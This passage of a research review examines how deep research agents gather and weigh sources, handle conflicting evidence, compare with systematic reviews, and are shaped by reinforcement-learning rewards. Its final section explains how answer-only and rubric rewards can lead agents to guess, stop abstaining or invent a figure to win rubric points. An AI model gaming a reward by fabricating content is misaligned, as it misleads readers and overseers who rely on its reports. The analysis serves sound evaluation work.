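Copied figures can also distort an average. Suppose a newspaper, a trade magazine and a consultant's website all repeat the Alderby figure. If the agent treats the six pages as six separate findings, the average rises from 2% to 7%, although nobody has measured anything new. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for deep research agents, addresses this by recording in its reference answers whether independent sources agree or disagree, or whether there is only one.

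### How a search becomes one-sided

Agents tend to favor early and repeated evidence, so the order of the search results can affect which side they read. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Open Deep Research, an open-source agent, on 36 debatable claims. Each claim had a fixed set of documents, and the search tool ranked the supporting ones first in one run and the opposing ones first in the other.

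Both runs in each pair began with the same query, but by the fourth search the agent had written different queries in 64% of pairs and chosen a different sequence of documents in 75%. The researchers scored each document from −1 to 1 by which side it supported. After the agent had read two documents, their average score differed by 0.58 between the two orders. In 49% of runs, this two-document average fell in a different category (for, against or neutral) from the average of the full set.

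Real reports use more than two documents, and search engines rarely list all the sources on one side before any on the other. On 200 medical review questions, where two other models each read four studies, the gap was smaller, at 0.24. The researchers also measured only what the agents read, and a report based on one-sided reading can still be suitably cautious.

Xiao and colleagues also tried to estimate what the full set of documents would show from the few that the agent read. Their method first predicts every document's score, then corrects the average prediction:

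estimate = average prediction + (1/K) × sum of [(actual score − predicted score) ÷ (N × p × s)]

N is the number of documents available and K is the maximum number of search rounds. For each document the agent read, p is the chance that it would choose that document and s is the chance that it would still be searching by then. Suppose an agent reads one of ten documents in a single round, and the score is 0.4 higher than predicted. The estimate rises by 0.08 if the agent had a 50% chance of choosing that document, but by 0.8 if the chance was 5%, because the document then represents others that the agent would usually miss. Corrections that large make estimates from short searches unreliable, so the method applies only part of each correction.

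For Open Deep Research, the method reduced the average error from 0.57 to 0.23. But the predictions alone, without any reading, had an error of 0.24, so the correction contributed almost nothing. The correction helped more on the medical questions, where the error was 0.26 for the predictions alone, 0.17 for the documents read and 0.16 for the full method. The method also needs a complete list of candidate documents and the probability of choosing each one, which nobody has for a commercial agent searching the open web.

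The kind of source matters as well as the side it takes. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) describes a chatbot that researchers built to retrieve its material from fringe papers on viXra, an online archive. Its answers were fluent and detailed, and the researchers saw no reason to think that non-specialists would doubt them. The case is extreme because the researchers chose the sources, but it shows that a well-written answer is not evidence of good sources.

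A more ordinary error is citing sources that are probably biased on the topic without telling the reader, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) calls source selection bias. The paper's example is a news story that relied on TASS, the Russian state news agency, for the claim that the port of Mariupol in Russian-controlled Ukraine was working at full capacity. A research report makes the same mistake if it cites a manufacturer's press release as evidence that a product works.

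Some systems tell the agent which kinds of source to prefer. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness*, suggest that their search agent put official documentation, standards and papers first, then companies' own announcements and news, then blogs and forums. This order should filter out some weak sources, but it also puts a manufacturer's own documentation in the top group, because that counts as official.

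The wording of the question can also bias the result. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found that language models' answers shifted toward the view expressed in the prompt, though much less when the prompt only hinted at it. The study didn't test research agents, where a slanted question could affect both the searches and the writing. An agent asked "Why do street closures hurt shops?" would probably find Cedarton before Alderby. DeepTRACE, an audit of commercial products, found that most reports on debate questions gave only one side.

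### Kinds of disagreement

How a report should present a disagreement depends on why the sources differ. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) gives a way to present each kind of disagreement. The table shows these applied to the invented town.

| Kind | Example | What the report should do |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated figure | An old page gives 8,000 visitors a day and a new one gives 10,000 | Use the new figure and note that the other is out of date |
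| Factual error | A newspaper gives the cost as £1.2 million, but the accounts show £2.1 million | Give the correct figure and briefly explain the error |
| Conflicting research | Takings rose in Alderby and fell in Cedarton | Present both results and describe how the studies differ |
| Difference of opinion | Residents disagree about whether the street is more pleasant | Present each view, and take a side only if the evidence strongly supports it |
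| No real conflict | One page reports that the street is closed to cars, and another that vans may enter before 10 a.m. | Combine the two facts |

Mishra and colleagues put conflicting research and differences of opinion in a single category. Separating them helps because an agent can often look for the reason two studies differ, whereas people may disagree even when they accept all the same facts.

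The categories come from Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*. They collected 458 questions with about nine search results each, and found that snippets often leave out what a reader needs to resolve a conflict. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955. In the full articles, these dates referred to different events, such as the start of a division or the release of a car, so an agent that read only the snippets could report a disagreement that doesn't exist.

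The same study shows that citation checks reveal little about how a model handles disagreement. When Gemini 2.5 Flash answered from search results, those results supported 96% of its factual sentences, but it handled disagreement properly on only 36% of questions with conflicting opinions or research. A language model judged how the answers handled disagreement, and it agreed with people on 89% of a sample of 100. The researchers also read a sample of the models' failures on these questions and found answers that gave a single view or strongly favored one. The answers were short, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is now old.

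Only five of the 458 questions had a factual error among their search results, perhaps because search engines demote unreliable pages. But when *DRNOISE* (2026) added a single plausible document that stated a wrong answer and left the correct records in place, accuracy fell by 48 percentage points for MiroFlow, a research agent running on GPT-5.4.

### ConflictScore

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, developed a way to measure how a text handles conflicting evidence:

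1. A language model splits the text into separate claims.
2. It compares each claim with each document and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A document that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it.
3. A claim is *conflicted* if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The first score is the share of claims that are conflicted.
4. The second score averages, over all claims, the number of contradicting documents divided by the number that either support or contradict the claim.

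Lower scores are better. In one example, a model wrote that IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, isn't fundamentally more secure than IPv4. One document supported the claim and five contradicted it, so it was conflicted, with a ratio of 5/6, or 0.83. The claim would pass an ordinary citation check if it cited the supporting document.

The team then gave three models the documents for 100 disputed questions and asked for a three-paragraph report on each question. The models didn't search. Of the three prompts, the basic one didn't mention disagreement, the second told the model to hedge and consider all perspectives, and the third added detailed rules about attributing information and avoiding definite claims. The table shows the average share of conflicted claims.

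| Model | Basic prompt | Instruction to hedge | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

The instructions made almost no difference, and the detailed rules made Qwen3's score slightly worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that the scoring may be partly responsible. Suppose a report states that the council calls the closure a success and the shopkeepers call it a failure. The first step splits this into two claims, and each may count as conflicted because the other side's document contradicts it. The vaguer sentence "opinions on the closure differ" would count as supported by both documents. A report that follows the instruction to attribute each view can therefore score worse than one that doesn't say who holds which view. Without human readers, the experiment can't show whether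 the reports failed to improve or improved in ways the score doesn't measure.

The labeling is also less reliable on this type of question. In a test with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method identified conflicts correctly for 93% of 2,293 claims overall. But in the dataset that supplied the 100 questions, it reported a conflict for 13 of the 79 claims that had none.

The experiment can't show whether the instructions caused needless hedging, because all 100 questions had conflicting evidence. The closest test measured changed answers rather than hedging, using multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. When the method found a conflict, the team showed it to the model and asked the model to reconsider. This corrected 37 to 74% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, and made 2 to 4% of the right ones wrong. In one case, a model had correctly answered that Singapore bans only the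 import and sale of chewing gum, but switched to the wrong answer because four documents stated that chewing it was also illegal. The case shows how a majority of pages can mislead a model that is trying to weigh them.

### Recording conflicts before writing

Having a model identify the kind of disagreement before it answers seems to help more than a general instruction to hedge. Cattan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash name the kind of conflict in one step and write the answer in the next. On questions with conflicting opinions or research, the share of answers that handled the disagreement properly rose from 36% to 73%. On questions without a conflict, the share that gave a clear, direct answer fell from 78% to 75%, or by about six questions. It fell to 71% when the model did both in a single step. Models often hedged on questions without a conflict, so needless hedging probably explains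 some of the drop, which is small compared with the gain.

The model classified the type of conflict correctly only 65% of the time. When the researchers supplied the correct label, it handled 88% of the conflicting-opinion questions properly, so more accurate classification could improve its answers further.

Mishra and colleagues trained small open models to take notes before answering. The models judge each document, name the kind of conflict, and then either answer or decline because the evidence is insufficient. The team also trained two of the models on the answers alone.

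| Result | Llama-3.1-8B: answers only | Llama-3.1-8B: with notes | Qwen2.5-7B: answers only | Qwen2.5-7B: with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that fit the kind of conflict | 72% | 79% | 73% | 77% |
| Refusals that were justified | 70% | 88% | 67% | 86% |

The improvement in the first row is uncertain because human reviewers agreed with the judges on only 74.5% of these verdicts. The second row is better evidence because its refusals are scored against known labels instead of by a judge. The notes made the models less likely to decline a question that the documents could answer, and made the output about ten times longer.

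These studies tested short answers. Chen and Bao apply a similar idea to long reports in a system that updates an existing report as new information appears. They instruct the writing agent to record a conflict before continuing if it notices that the evidence for a planned chapter contradicts an earlier chapter or that chapter's recorded evidence. The agent must then explain the conflict and any uncertainty in the text. It checks for conflicts again after writing each chapter.

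A record like this could keep a report from presenting a result as settled in one chapter and disputed in another. It can't include a disagreement if the agent read only one side. The system's tests measured overall quality, similarity to the previous report and cost. They didn't compare versions with and without the conflict record, so its effect is unknown.

In the same system, an agent that can't reopen a source during an update, for instance because the site blocks it, is instructed to keep the old facts unchanged. This prevents a temporary failure from deleting good material, but it can also leave an outdated figure in a report with a new date.

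### False balance

An agent that tries to present every side can make the opposite mistake and give a poorly supported view as much weight as a well-supported one. Suppose a blogger in the invented town claims, without data, that street closures always ruin shops. A report that presented this claim as equal to the three studies would mislead the council, even if it quoted every source accurately.

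ConflictScore gives every document the same weight, so a writer could get a better, lower score by adding a caveat from an unreliable page. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method ignores reliability. When they had a model assess the documents' trustworthiness before reconsidering its answers to the multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose only from 85.0% to 85.2%.

Some evidence suggests that models resist false balance when users push for it. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that language models didn't retreat from the scientific consensus when users doubted it. For some models this resistance seemed accidental, and it didn't carry over reliably to later turns or other subjects. A research agent also encounters doubt in the pages it retrieves, where an unsupported opinion can look much like a finding. To avoid false balance, the report has to state how much evidence each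 side has, in this case three studies on one side and a blog post without data on the other.

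## What reports miss compared with systematic reviews

An agent can weigh only the evidence it finds. Medical researchers who need all the evidence on a question carry out a *systematic review*, which follows a fixed procedure for finding and choosing studies. Several teams have compared AI-written answers with such reviews, and the answers usually left out a large share of the studies in the reviews.

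### What a systematic review does

Reviewers start with a protocol that sets out the question, where they will search and which studies they will include. A medical protocol usually specifies the patients, the treatment, what the treatment is compared with and the outcome. The reviewers then search one or more databases and check every record against these criteria, first by title and abstract, then by full text.

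*Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* (Bencze, Sokolowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of PubMed, a database of medical research, for studies of AI in dental implant treatment. The researchers found 124 articles, rejected 83 from their titles and abstracts, read the other 41 in full and excluded 18 more, which left 23. Reviewers often combine the results of studies that measure the same outcome into one estimate, a method called *meta-analysis*.

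Reviewers also record what they leave out. According to *ReviewPilot* (2026), under the PRISMA reporting guideline they should state how many records software excluded and how many a person excluded. The flow chart for the paper's own screening system shows 3,000 initial records, 336 reports it couldn't obtain, and 1,341 included studies.

A deep research agent searches until it has enough material to write an answer, rather than working through a fixed list of records. Its report doesn't normally account for the studies it leaves out, so a reader can't tell whether the agent rejected a study, failed to open it or never found it.

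### How missing studies change a result

*Source recall* is the share of the relevant studies that a report includes, and *source precision* is the share of the included studies that are relevant. If 20 studies meet the criteria for relevance and a report includes ten studies, eight of them relevant, its source recall is 8/20, or 40%, and its source precision is 8/10, or 80%. These measures differ from citation recall and citation precision, on which a report can score 100% while omitting most of the evidence.

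Suppose six trials have tested whether a pill helps people sleep longer, and each trial's estimate has a standard error of eight minutes. A meta-analysis gives more weight to more precise trials, but these are equally precise, so the combined estimate is their ordinary average. Its 95% confidence interval is that average plus or minus 1.96 × 8/√n minutes, where n is the number of trials.

| Trials included | Extra sleep in each trial (minutes) | Average | 95% confidence interval |
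|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 16, 12, 10, 4, −6, −12 | 4.0 | −2.4 to 10.4 |
| Without the two worst results | 16, 12, 10, 4 | 10.5 | 2.7 to 18.3 |
| Without the best and the worst | 12, 10, 4, −6 | 5.0 | −2.8 to 12.8 |

The harm from missing studies depends on which ones are missing as well as how many. The six trials together don't show that the pill works, because the interval includes zero. A report that missed the two trials with the worst results would conclude that the pill works, while a report that missed the best and the worst would reach the same conclusion as the full review. Both reports would include four of the six trials, a recall of 67%.

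Similar changes happen in real reviews. *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier check of eight reviews of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome. Six had missed a total of 22 eligible trials. The checkers also found 35 trials that had been wrongly included and 80 errors in copying data. Correcting these problems changed whether the result was statistically significant in 4 of 16 meta-analyses, though the figures don't show how much the missing trials contributed.

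Hamilton and colleagues repeated ten meta-analyses and got a meaningfully different result in only one, and in none after resolving discrepancies. But they worked from the articles the original reviewers had found, so this isn't evidence that missing studies are harmless.

### Comparisons with experts' reference lists

The earliest large comparison, *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), used 100 published academic surveys, which summarize a field but needn't follow a systematic procedure. It turned the surveys into research questions, each with a cutoff date, and compared the agents' references with those in the corresponding survey.

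| Agent, July 2025 | References per report | Source precision | Source recall | Cited statements that matched their source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 9.9 | 38.5% | 3.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 32.4 | 14.5% | 3.6% | 72.9% |

Recall was low partly because the surveys' reference lists were long, averaging 153 entries. A report with ten references could cover at most 6.5% of such a list. Li and colleagues treat recall as a secondary measure because many references in a survey support the same point. Still, the reports were much more faithful than complete.

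*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents against a shorter list of papers. For each of 72 highly cited surveys about language models, it counted only the papers that the experts had placed in their classification of the field, about 53 per survey. The best of seven agents, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% of them. The best of three newer agents found 25.1%, but the improvement came mainly from listing more papers, which lowered precision.

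A narrower question should be easier, because fewer papers can answer it. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) used a 2006 review that had collected, from 19 papers, measurements of how strongly calcium binds to troponin C, a protein in heart muscle. The team ran seven research agents five times each and asked them for up to 20 papers published before 2005.

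Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average recall, 53.7%, but its runs ranged from 37 to 74%. GPT-5.5 averaged 38.9%, and Edison, a specialized literature-search agent, averaged 29.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall ranged from 5 to 37%. Qwen3.7-Plus invented 45% of its references, and GLM-5.2 invented 29%.

Some of the omissions may have been reasonable. Opus listed about 21 papers per run, and about ten of them were among the 19. The others could include suitable papers that the 2006 review had left out, and with a limit of 20, an agent had little room to list those as well as the 19.

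Finding the papers was nevertheless a bigger obstacle than reading them. When Romanov and colleagues supplied eight of the papers, GPT-5.5 extracted 90% of the measurements and experimental conditions correctly. When it had to find the papers itself, it recovered 37%, even with its five runs combined. For Opus, the figures were 86% and 40%.

### Comparisons with systematic reviews

Bencze and colleagues gave ChatGPT's deep research the same search terms and criteria they used for their own review of dental studies in May 2025. ChatGPT took 19 minutes, while the two people who searched by hand took 13 and 15 hours. It included 11 of their 23 studies, a recall of 48%, and cited two studies that didn't exist. The true recall may be lower, because the paper's topic-by-topic lists include 17 missed articles, while its totals imply only 12.

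Missing articles didn't always affect the conclusion. ChatGPT missed seven articles about recognizing implants in X-rays but still reported that AI does this with more than 90% accuracy. One of the missed articles reports an accuracy of 93.8 to 98%. This was a single run on one topic, so it can't show how often missing articles change a report's conclusions.

*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026), the largest recent comparison, tested ordinary chatbots with web search, which search less than deep research agents do. Liu, Jin and colleagues took 20 reviews published in 2026 by Cochrane, an organization known for rigorous systematic reviews of medical treatments. They asked three chatbots for the original studies on each review's question and collected 720 answers.

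| Chatbot | Studies per answer | Source precision | Source recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.8 | 64.6% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.3 | 52.3% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9 | 69.0% | 17.3% |

The precision figures are probably too low, because the prompts were broader than the reviews' criteria and some of the extra studies may have been relevant. Recall was much higher than for older AI search tools, which missed a median of 91% of studies in a 2025 review cited by Bencze and colleagues. But a quarter of the studies that Cochrane had included appeared in none of the 720 answers.

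The chatbots had instructions not to rely on existing reviews. In ordinary use, an agent could find the Cochrane review and cite it directly, which would often be the best answer.

Systematic reviews miss useful studies too. Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, asked ChatGPT-5 with web search for 59 clinical studies in total, to match the number in four published cardiology reviews. The two sets shared 25 studies. Cardiologists rated seven of the studies found only in the reviews as key references, along with seven found only by ChatGPT. But ten of ChatGPT's 59 references didn't exist, all of them listed after the eleventh place in a list.

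Few studies compare the conclusions of reports and systematic reviews as well as their sources. For *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write reports on the questions behind 86 published meta-analyses, using a fixed collection of 140,585 articles. They labeled each conclusion positive, negative or mixed. The reports' conclusions had the same label as those of the original meta-analyses in 51 to 62% of cases, depending on the system.

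Systems that included more of the relevant articles didn't clearly match the reviews' conclusions more often. Open Deep Research included 27% of the relevant articles and a simpler system based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro included 51%, but both matched the conclusion 51% of the time. Misreading or misweighing the evidence may therefore matter as much as missing it, although a sample of 86 is too small to detect modest differences.

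### Two runs of the same question

An agent may also find different sources each time it runs. A common measure of the overlap between two reports is *Jaccard similarity*, the number of sources that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either. If two reports cite ten sources each and share five, the similarity is 5/15, or 0.33.

In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) sent Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity question ten times in one day. The reports cited a median of 79 web addresses, and the median similarity between two reports' citations was just over 0.01, which means two typical reports shared only one or two addresses. The similarity was 0.12 for the organizations, products and other names mentioned, so the reports overlapped more in what they discussed than in what they cited.

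The references from other products also vary between runs, though usually less. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) ran one prompt three times in the deep research tools from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. About 70% of references changed between runs of even the most consistent tool. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) compared reports that Asta, an academic research assistant, produced on two occasions. Between 34% and 95% of the references in the first report reappeared in the second, depending on the question.

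Different links can lead to the same evidence. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) reports that repeated searches often return different pages from the same sites. Overlap is therefore higher when comparing whole sites instead of pages. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) puts this site-level overlap at about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity. These figures are for search answers, which are shorter than deep research reports.

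The question also affects how many relevant sources exist. Thousands of pages could support a general report on cybersecurity, but only a limited number of trials test a particular treatment. In the comparison with Cochrane, the chatbots' repeated answers had an average similarity of 0.56 to 0.80, counting only studies that Cochrane had included.

When a question has a limited number of relevant sources, two complete reports would cite nearly the same ones, so low overlap suggests that at least one report is incomplete. High overlap is less informative, because an agent can omit the same sources every time. In the Cochrane comparison, GPT-5.5 gave the most consistent answers, but its 12 answers per question together covered only 69% of the studies, compared with 63% for an average answer.

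Human searches aren't perfectly repeatable either. In a study by Hamilton and colleagues, two information specialists reran 43 database searches, and in about half of the searches the number of records differed from the original by more than 10%. But a published search strategy lets someone else investigate the difference, and a deep research report rarely gives enough detail to do so.

### Where the studies disappear

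A report can miss a study because the search never returned it, the agent stopped too soon, or the agent found it but didn't use it. Xie and colleagues could separate these causes because they knew which articles each system had seen. All three systems in the table used GPT-5.4.

| System | Relevant articles in the search results | Relevant articles in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Single step: 200 search results, then a report | 91.7% | 48.4% |
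| ProtoMA, which screens each article before writing | 79.3% | 39.3% |
| GPT-Researcher, a research agent | 72.3% | 30.3% |

For every 100 relevant articles, GPT-Researcher's searches missed about 28, and its report left out another 42 that the searches had found. Better search results wouldn't have solved the problem in the single-step system, which included just 48.0% of the relevant articles even when it was given only those. The systems worked mainly from titles and abstracts, which sometimes lack the details needed to judge a study, so caution may explain some of the exclusions. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (Azime, Belay and Tonja, 2025) describes the same problem in a small test of Google's product, which looked at many relevant sources and often didn't mention them.

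**Early stopping.** GPT-Researcher and Open Deep Research could each retrieve up to 200 articles per question but averaged only 47 and 36, partly because their searches kept returning the same articles. On a sample of 12 questions, GPT-Researcher's searches returned 260 results but only 48 different articles. More searches won't help much unless the queries also change. Retrieval also limited coverage in Chaganti's laptop experiment.

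The best search tool in MetaSyn placed 54% of the relevant articles in its top 20 results and 92% in its top 200, so an agent that reads only the first results will miss many of them. Ranking may also favor large studies. In the Cochrane comparison, each doubling of a trial's sample size raised the odds that a chatbot would cite it by 50%. Liu, Jin and colleagues couldn't tell whether this came from the search engine, the model's training or a preference for stronger evidence. Large trials usually carry more weight in a meta-analysis, so missing small ones changes the combined result less, unless most of the small ones found the opposite effect.

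The evidence that paywalls keep studies out of reports is weak. In the troponin test, 37% of the real papers that agents cited were behind paywalls, and agents often cite pages they haven't opened. In the Cochrane comparison, free access had no significant effect on whether the chatbots cited a study. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* found that Elicit, an AI research tool, missed 21 studies from a Cochrane review of breast reconstruction. All 21 were in the database it searches, but only seven were free to read. Without knowing what share of the studies Elicit did find were free to read, we can't tell whether paywalls were responsible. Paywalls are more likely to affect how fully an agent can report a study.

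### Tools that screen every record

Software built for systematic reviews retrieves many irrelevant records to avoid missing relevant ones. *Human‐in‐the‐Loop Artificial Intelligence System for Systematic Literature Review* describes a search tool that found 76.8% of the studies in a set of Cochrane reviews. Its precision was 1.8%, so a person or another program had to check about 55 records for each relevant study. Searches written by experts usually have a precision of 1 to 5%. The chatbots in the Cochrane comparison had a precision above 50%, which suggests that they weren't searching exhaustively.

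In a separate test, the same software's screening tool kept 97.1% of the relevant records, compared with 94.4% for human reviewers. It also kept many more irrelevant ones, and it had first learned from human decisions on the same reviews. Screening can't recover a study that the search missed, so the search remains the weaker step.

Some parts of reviewing can be automated more reliably. In *Combining search filters for randomized controlled trials with the Cochrane RCT Classifier* (Moberg and Gornitzki, 2025), a Cochrane program that identifies randomized trials recognized 99.6% of 1,103 trials. Recognizing a randomized trial is easier than deciding whether it answers a particular question. Screening a fixed set of records is also much more repeatable than an open search. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, Gemini 2.0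 Flash kept every relevant study from one review in all three runs and left 43 or 44 articles for people to check each time.

Researchers still disagree about how much screening to delegate to AI. *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, which had GPT-5 rank abstracts for 25 Cochrane reviews, concludes in its title that people must still review every abstract. It applied a strict standard that required a tool to place every eligible study in the top 500 abstracts or the top 15%.

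### When full coverage matters

Coverage matters most when one more study could change the answer, as with combined estimates of a treatment's effect, searches for rare harms, and claims that no study of something exists. Bencze and colleagues suggest using deep research to check whether a research topic is new, but an agent that misses half the studies could easily make a well-studied topic look new.

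Someone who wants an introduction to a subject, a few good papers or the answer to a factual question needs relevant sources, but not all of them. When Di Febo and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for ten references, about 90% were relevant and none were invented. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026) concluded from tests in 2024 that chatbots may be adequate for limited needs but can't replace a database for a systematic review.

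An agent can still be useful as an extra search in a systematic review, where missing most of the studies does no harm because people also search the databases. In the breast reconstruction comparison, Elicit found four eligible studies that the Cochrane reviewers had missed.

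## What training rewards, and what it leaves out

Developers train many research agents with reinforcement learning. A program or a language-model judge scores each attempt at a task, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. If the score doesn't depend on whether the sources support the text, training can make reports less faithful while their scores rise.

A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same question:

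advantage = (attempt's score − group's average score) ÷ group's standard deviation

If four reports score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their advantages are about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Training makes reports like the first two more likely and reports like the last two less likely. If the first report scored highest because of an invented statistic, training also makes invented statistics more likely. If all four reports score the same, the agent learns nothing from that question.

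Before this stage, developers usually have the model imitate example trajectories, often from a stronger model.

### Rewards for correct short answers

The simplest reward depends only on the final answer. In *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (2025), a correct answer in the right format earns 1 and anything else earns 0. *DeepResearcher* (2025) scores the word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer, which can give a wrong answer partial credit. "University of Leeds" would score 0.67 if the right answer were "University of York", because two of the three words match. *DeepResearcher* notes, with a reference to OpenAI's system card for deep research, that long answers may need more sophisticated rewards.

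Rewards like these encourage guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and an admission that the evidence is insufficient both earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, so guessing beats abstaining unless p is zero. If a wrong answer instead earns −λ, a guess earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which beats abstaining only when p is greater than λ ÷ (1 + λ).

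| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |

*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes a widely used "format reward" that gives an agent a small positive score for a wrong answer. If abstaining scores zero, the agent does better by answering even when it has no chance of being right.

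Training on such rewards makes agents less likely to abstain. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested Search-R1, an open method for training models to search, on questions whose supporting evidence the researchers had deleted. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions before training and on between 3% and 14% within 100 training steps. One remedy, in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), makes "not enough information" an explicit option during training.

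Answer-only rewards also give the agent no reason to keep searching once it has a plausible answer. In *EchoSpec*, agents reached the primary evidence in 53 to 72% of runs when the search results contained one echo of a claim, but in only 20 to 31% with eight. *EchoSpec* attributes the drop to training questions that never reward searching past the echoes.

Agents trained mainly on short-answer questions can omit citations altogether when they write full reports. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested two such agents, Search-R1 and Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, on tasks that called for full reports, and neither cited its sources. Tongyi's reports still earned 89.5% of the rubric points on a set of scientific questions, close to the 92.4% for the team's own agent, which does cite.

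### Training agents to state their confidence

An agent can only respond sensibly to a penalty if it can estimate its chance of being right. In *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (April 2026), Yuan, Wang and Lei built an agent that gives such estimates. It divides a report into questions, and a search model answers each one, giving a confidence score after every search or page it reads. The search model comes from *SafeWork-R1* (2025), which describes a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts the weights of its rewards during training. Yuan and colleagues say the training optimized both the accuracy of the answers and the confidence scores.

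Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. On a set of difficult search questions, the model's normalized calibration error was 0.34, where 0 would be perfect. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.36 and GPT-4o 0.39, so the improvement over them was small. The test covered short answers, and calibration may be worse for the claims in a report.

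One of the paper's examples shows how confidence can rise without new evidence. The model searched for the principles of the investor Duan Yongping and gave a confidence of 3. It then opened one of the results, which returned the same sentence the search had already shown, and its confidence rose to 8. The paper also concludes that the method "significantly increases user trust", but its experiments measure accuracy, calibration and report quality, none of which shows whether users trust the reports or whether they should.

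Other researchers use confidence during training. *CAS* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) penalizes trajectories that lead to low-confidence answers. *DualStake* (2026) has a Search-R1 agent state its confidence after each search and after the answer.

### Rubrics for whole reports

A report has no single correct answer, so developers often score it with a rubric. A judge marks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of the available points. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes a system that converts a judge's rubric scores for the finished report into a reward.

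Suppose a rubric for the report on the High Street closure has five equally weighted points, one of which is the effect on parking. The agent has found evidence on the other four but nothing on parking. It scores 80% if it leaves parking out, but it can score 100% if it writes "the scheme removed 45 parking spaces", because a judge that sees only the report can't tell that the number is invented.

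Adding a reward for citations may not change this. Suppose the rubric score makes up 80% of the total reward and citation recall makes up 20%, and the report's 49 other claims are all supported.

| Report | Rubric | Citation recall | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out parking | 80% | 49/49 | 0.84 |
| Invents a figure | 100% | 49/50 | 0.996 |

The invented sentence gains 0.16 from the rubric and loses only 0.004 from citation recall. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) trains a medical agent with a stricter design, which rewards a correct answer only if the agent's evidence passes a check against what it retrieved.

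Shao and colleagues tried to improve the rubric itself. They trained DR Tulu, an agent with eight billion parameters, using rubrics that change as the agent does:

1. Before training, software searches the web or research papers for each question, and a language model writes criteria based on the results.
2. During training, the agent writes eight responses to a question. A language model compares them and adds criteria that reward their strengths or penalize their faults.
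3. A judge scores every response on every criterion.
4. The system drops any added criterion on which all the responses score the same, and keeps at most five that best separate them.

Searching makes the criteria more specific. A criterion such as "The response should discuss benchmarks" rewards any benchmark, including an invented one, while a criterion that names the benchmarks doesn't. About 22% of the criteria that a model wrote from memory specified a fact, compared with 56% of those based on a search. But the judge still sees only the question, the response and one criterion, so it can't check the response against its sources. And if all eight responses make the same mistake, the fourth step drops any criterion that penalizes it, because that criterion can't separate the responses.

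### O-Researcher

*O-Researcher*, published by a team at OPPO in January 2026, shows what can happen to citations when the reward doesn't cover them. The team trained Qwen2.5-72B to imitate about 3,500 research trajectories, then used reinforcement learning. A judge's score for comprehensiveness, insight, following instructions and readability made up 60% of the reward. Another 20% depended on how often the agent searched and opened pages, and the last 20% on correct formatting. The table shows the results on DeepResearch Bench.

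| Stage | Report quality | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.4 | 44.3% | 9.0 |
| After imitation | 46.2 | 29.1% | 22.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 48.5 | 32.0% | 26.0 |

Accuracy fell during the imitation stage, so the reward didn't cause the drop. The team attributes it to redundancy and noise in longer, more complex reports. If "effective citations" are those that passed the check, unsupported citations rose from about 11 of 20 per report in the original model to about 55 of 81 in the final one.

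The paper credits reinforcement learning with linking claims more strictly to evidence. But no part of the reward measures that link, and a three-point rise on 100 tasks could be due to chance.

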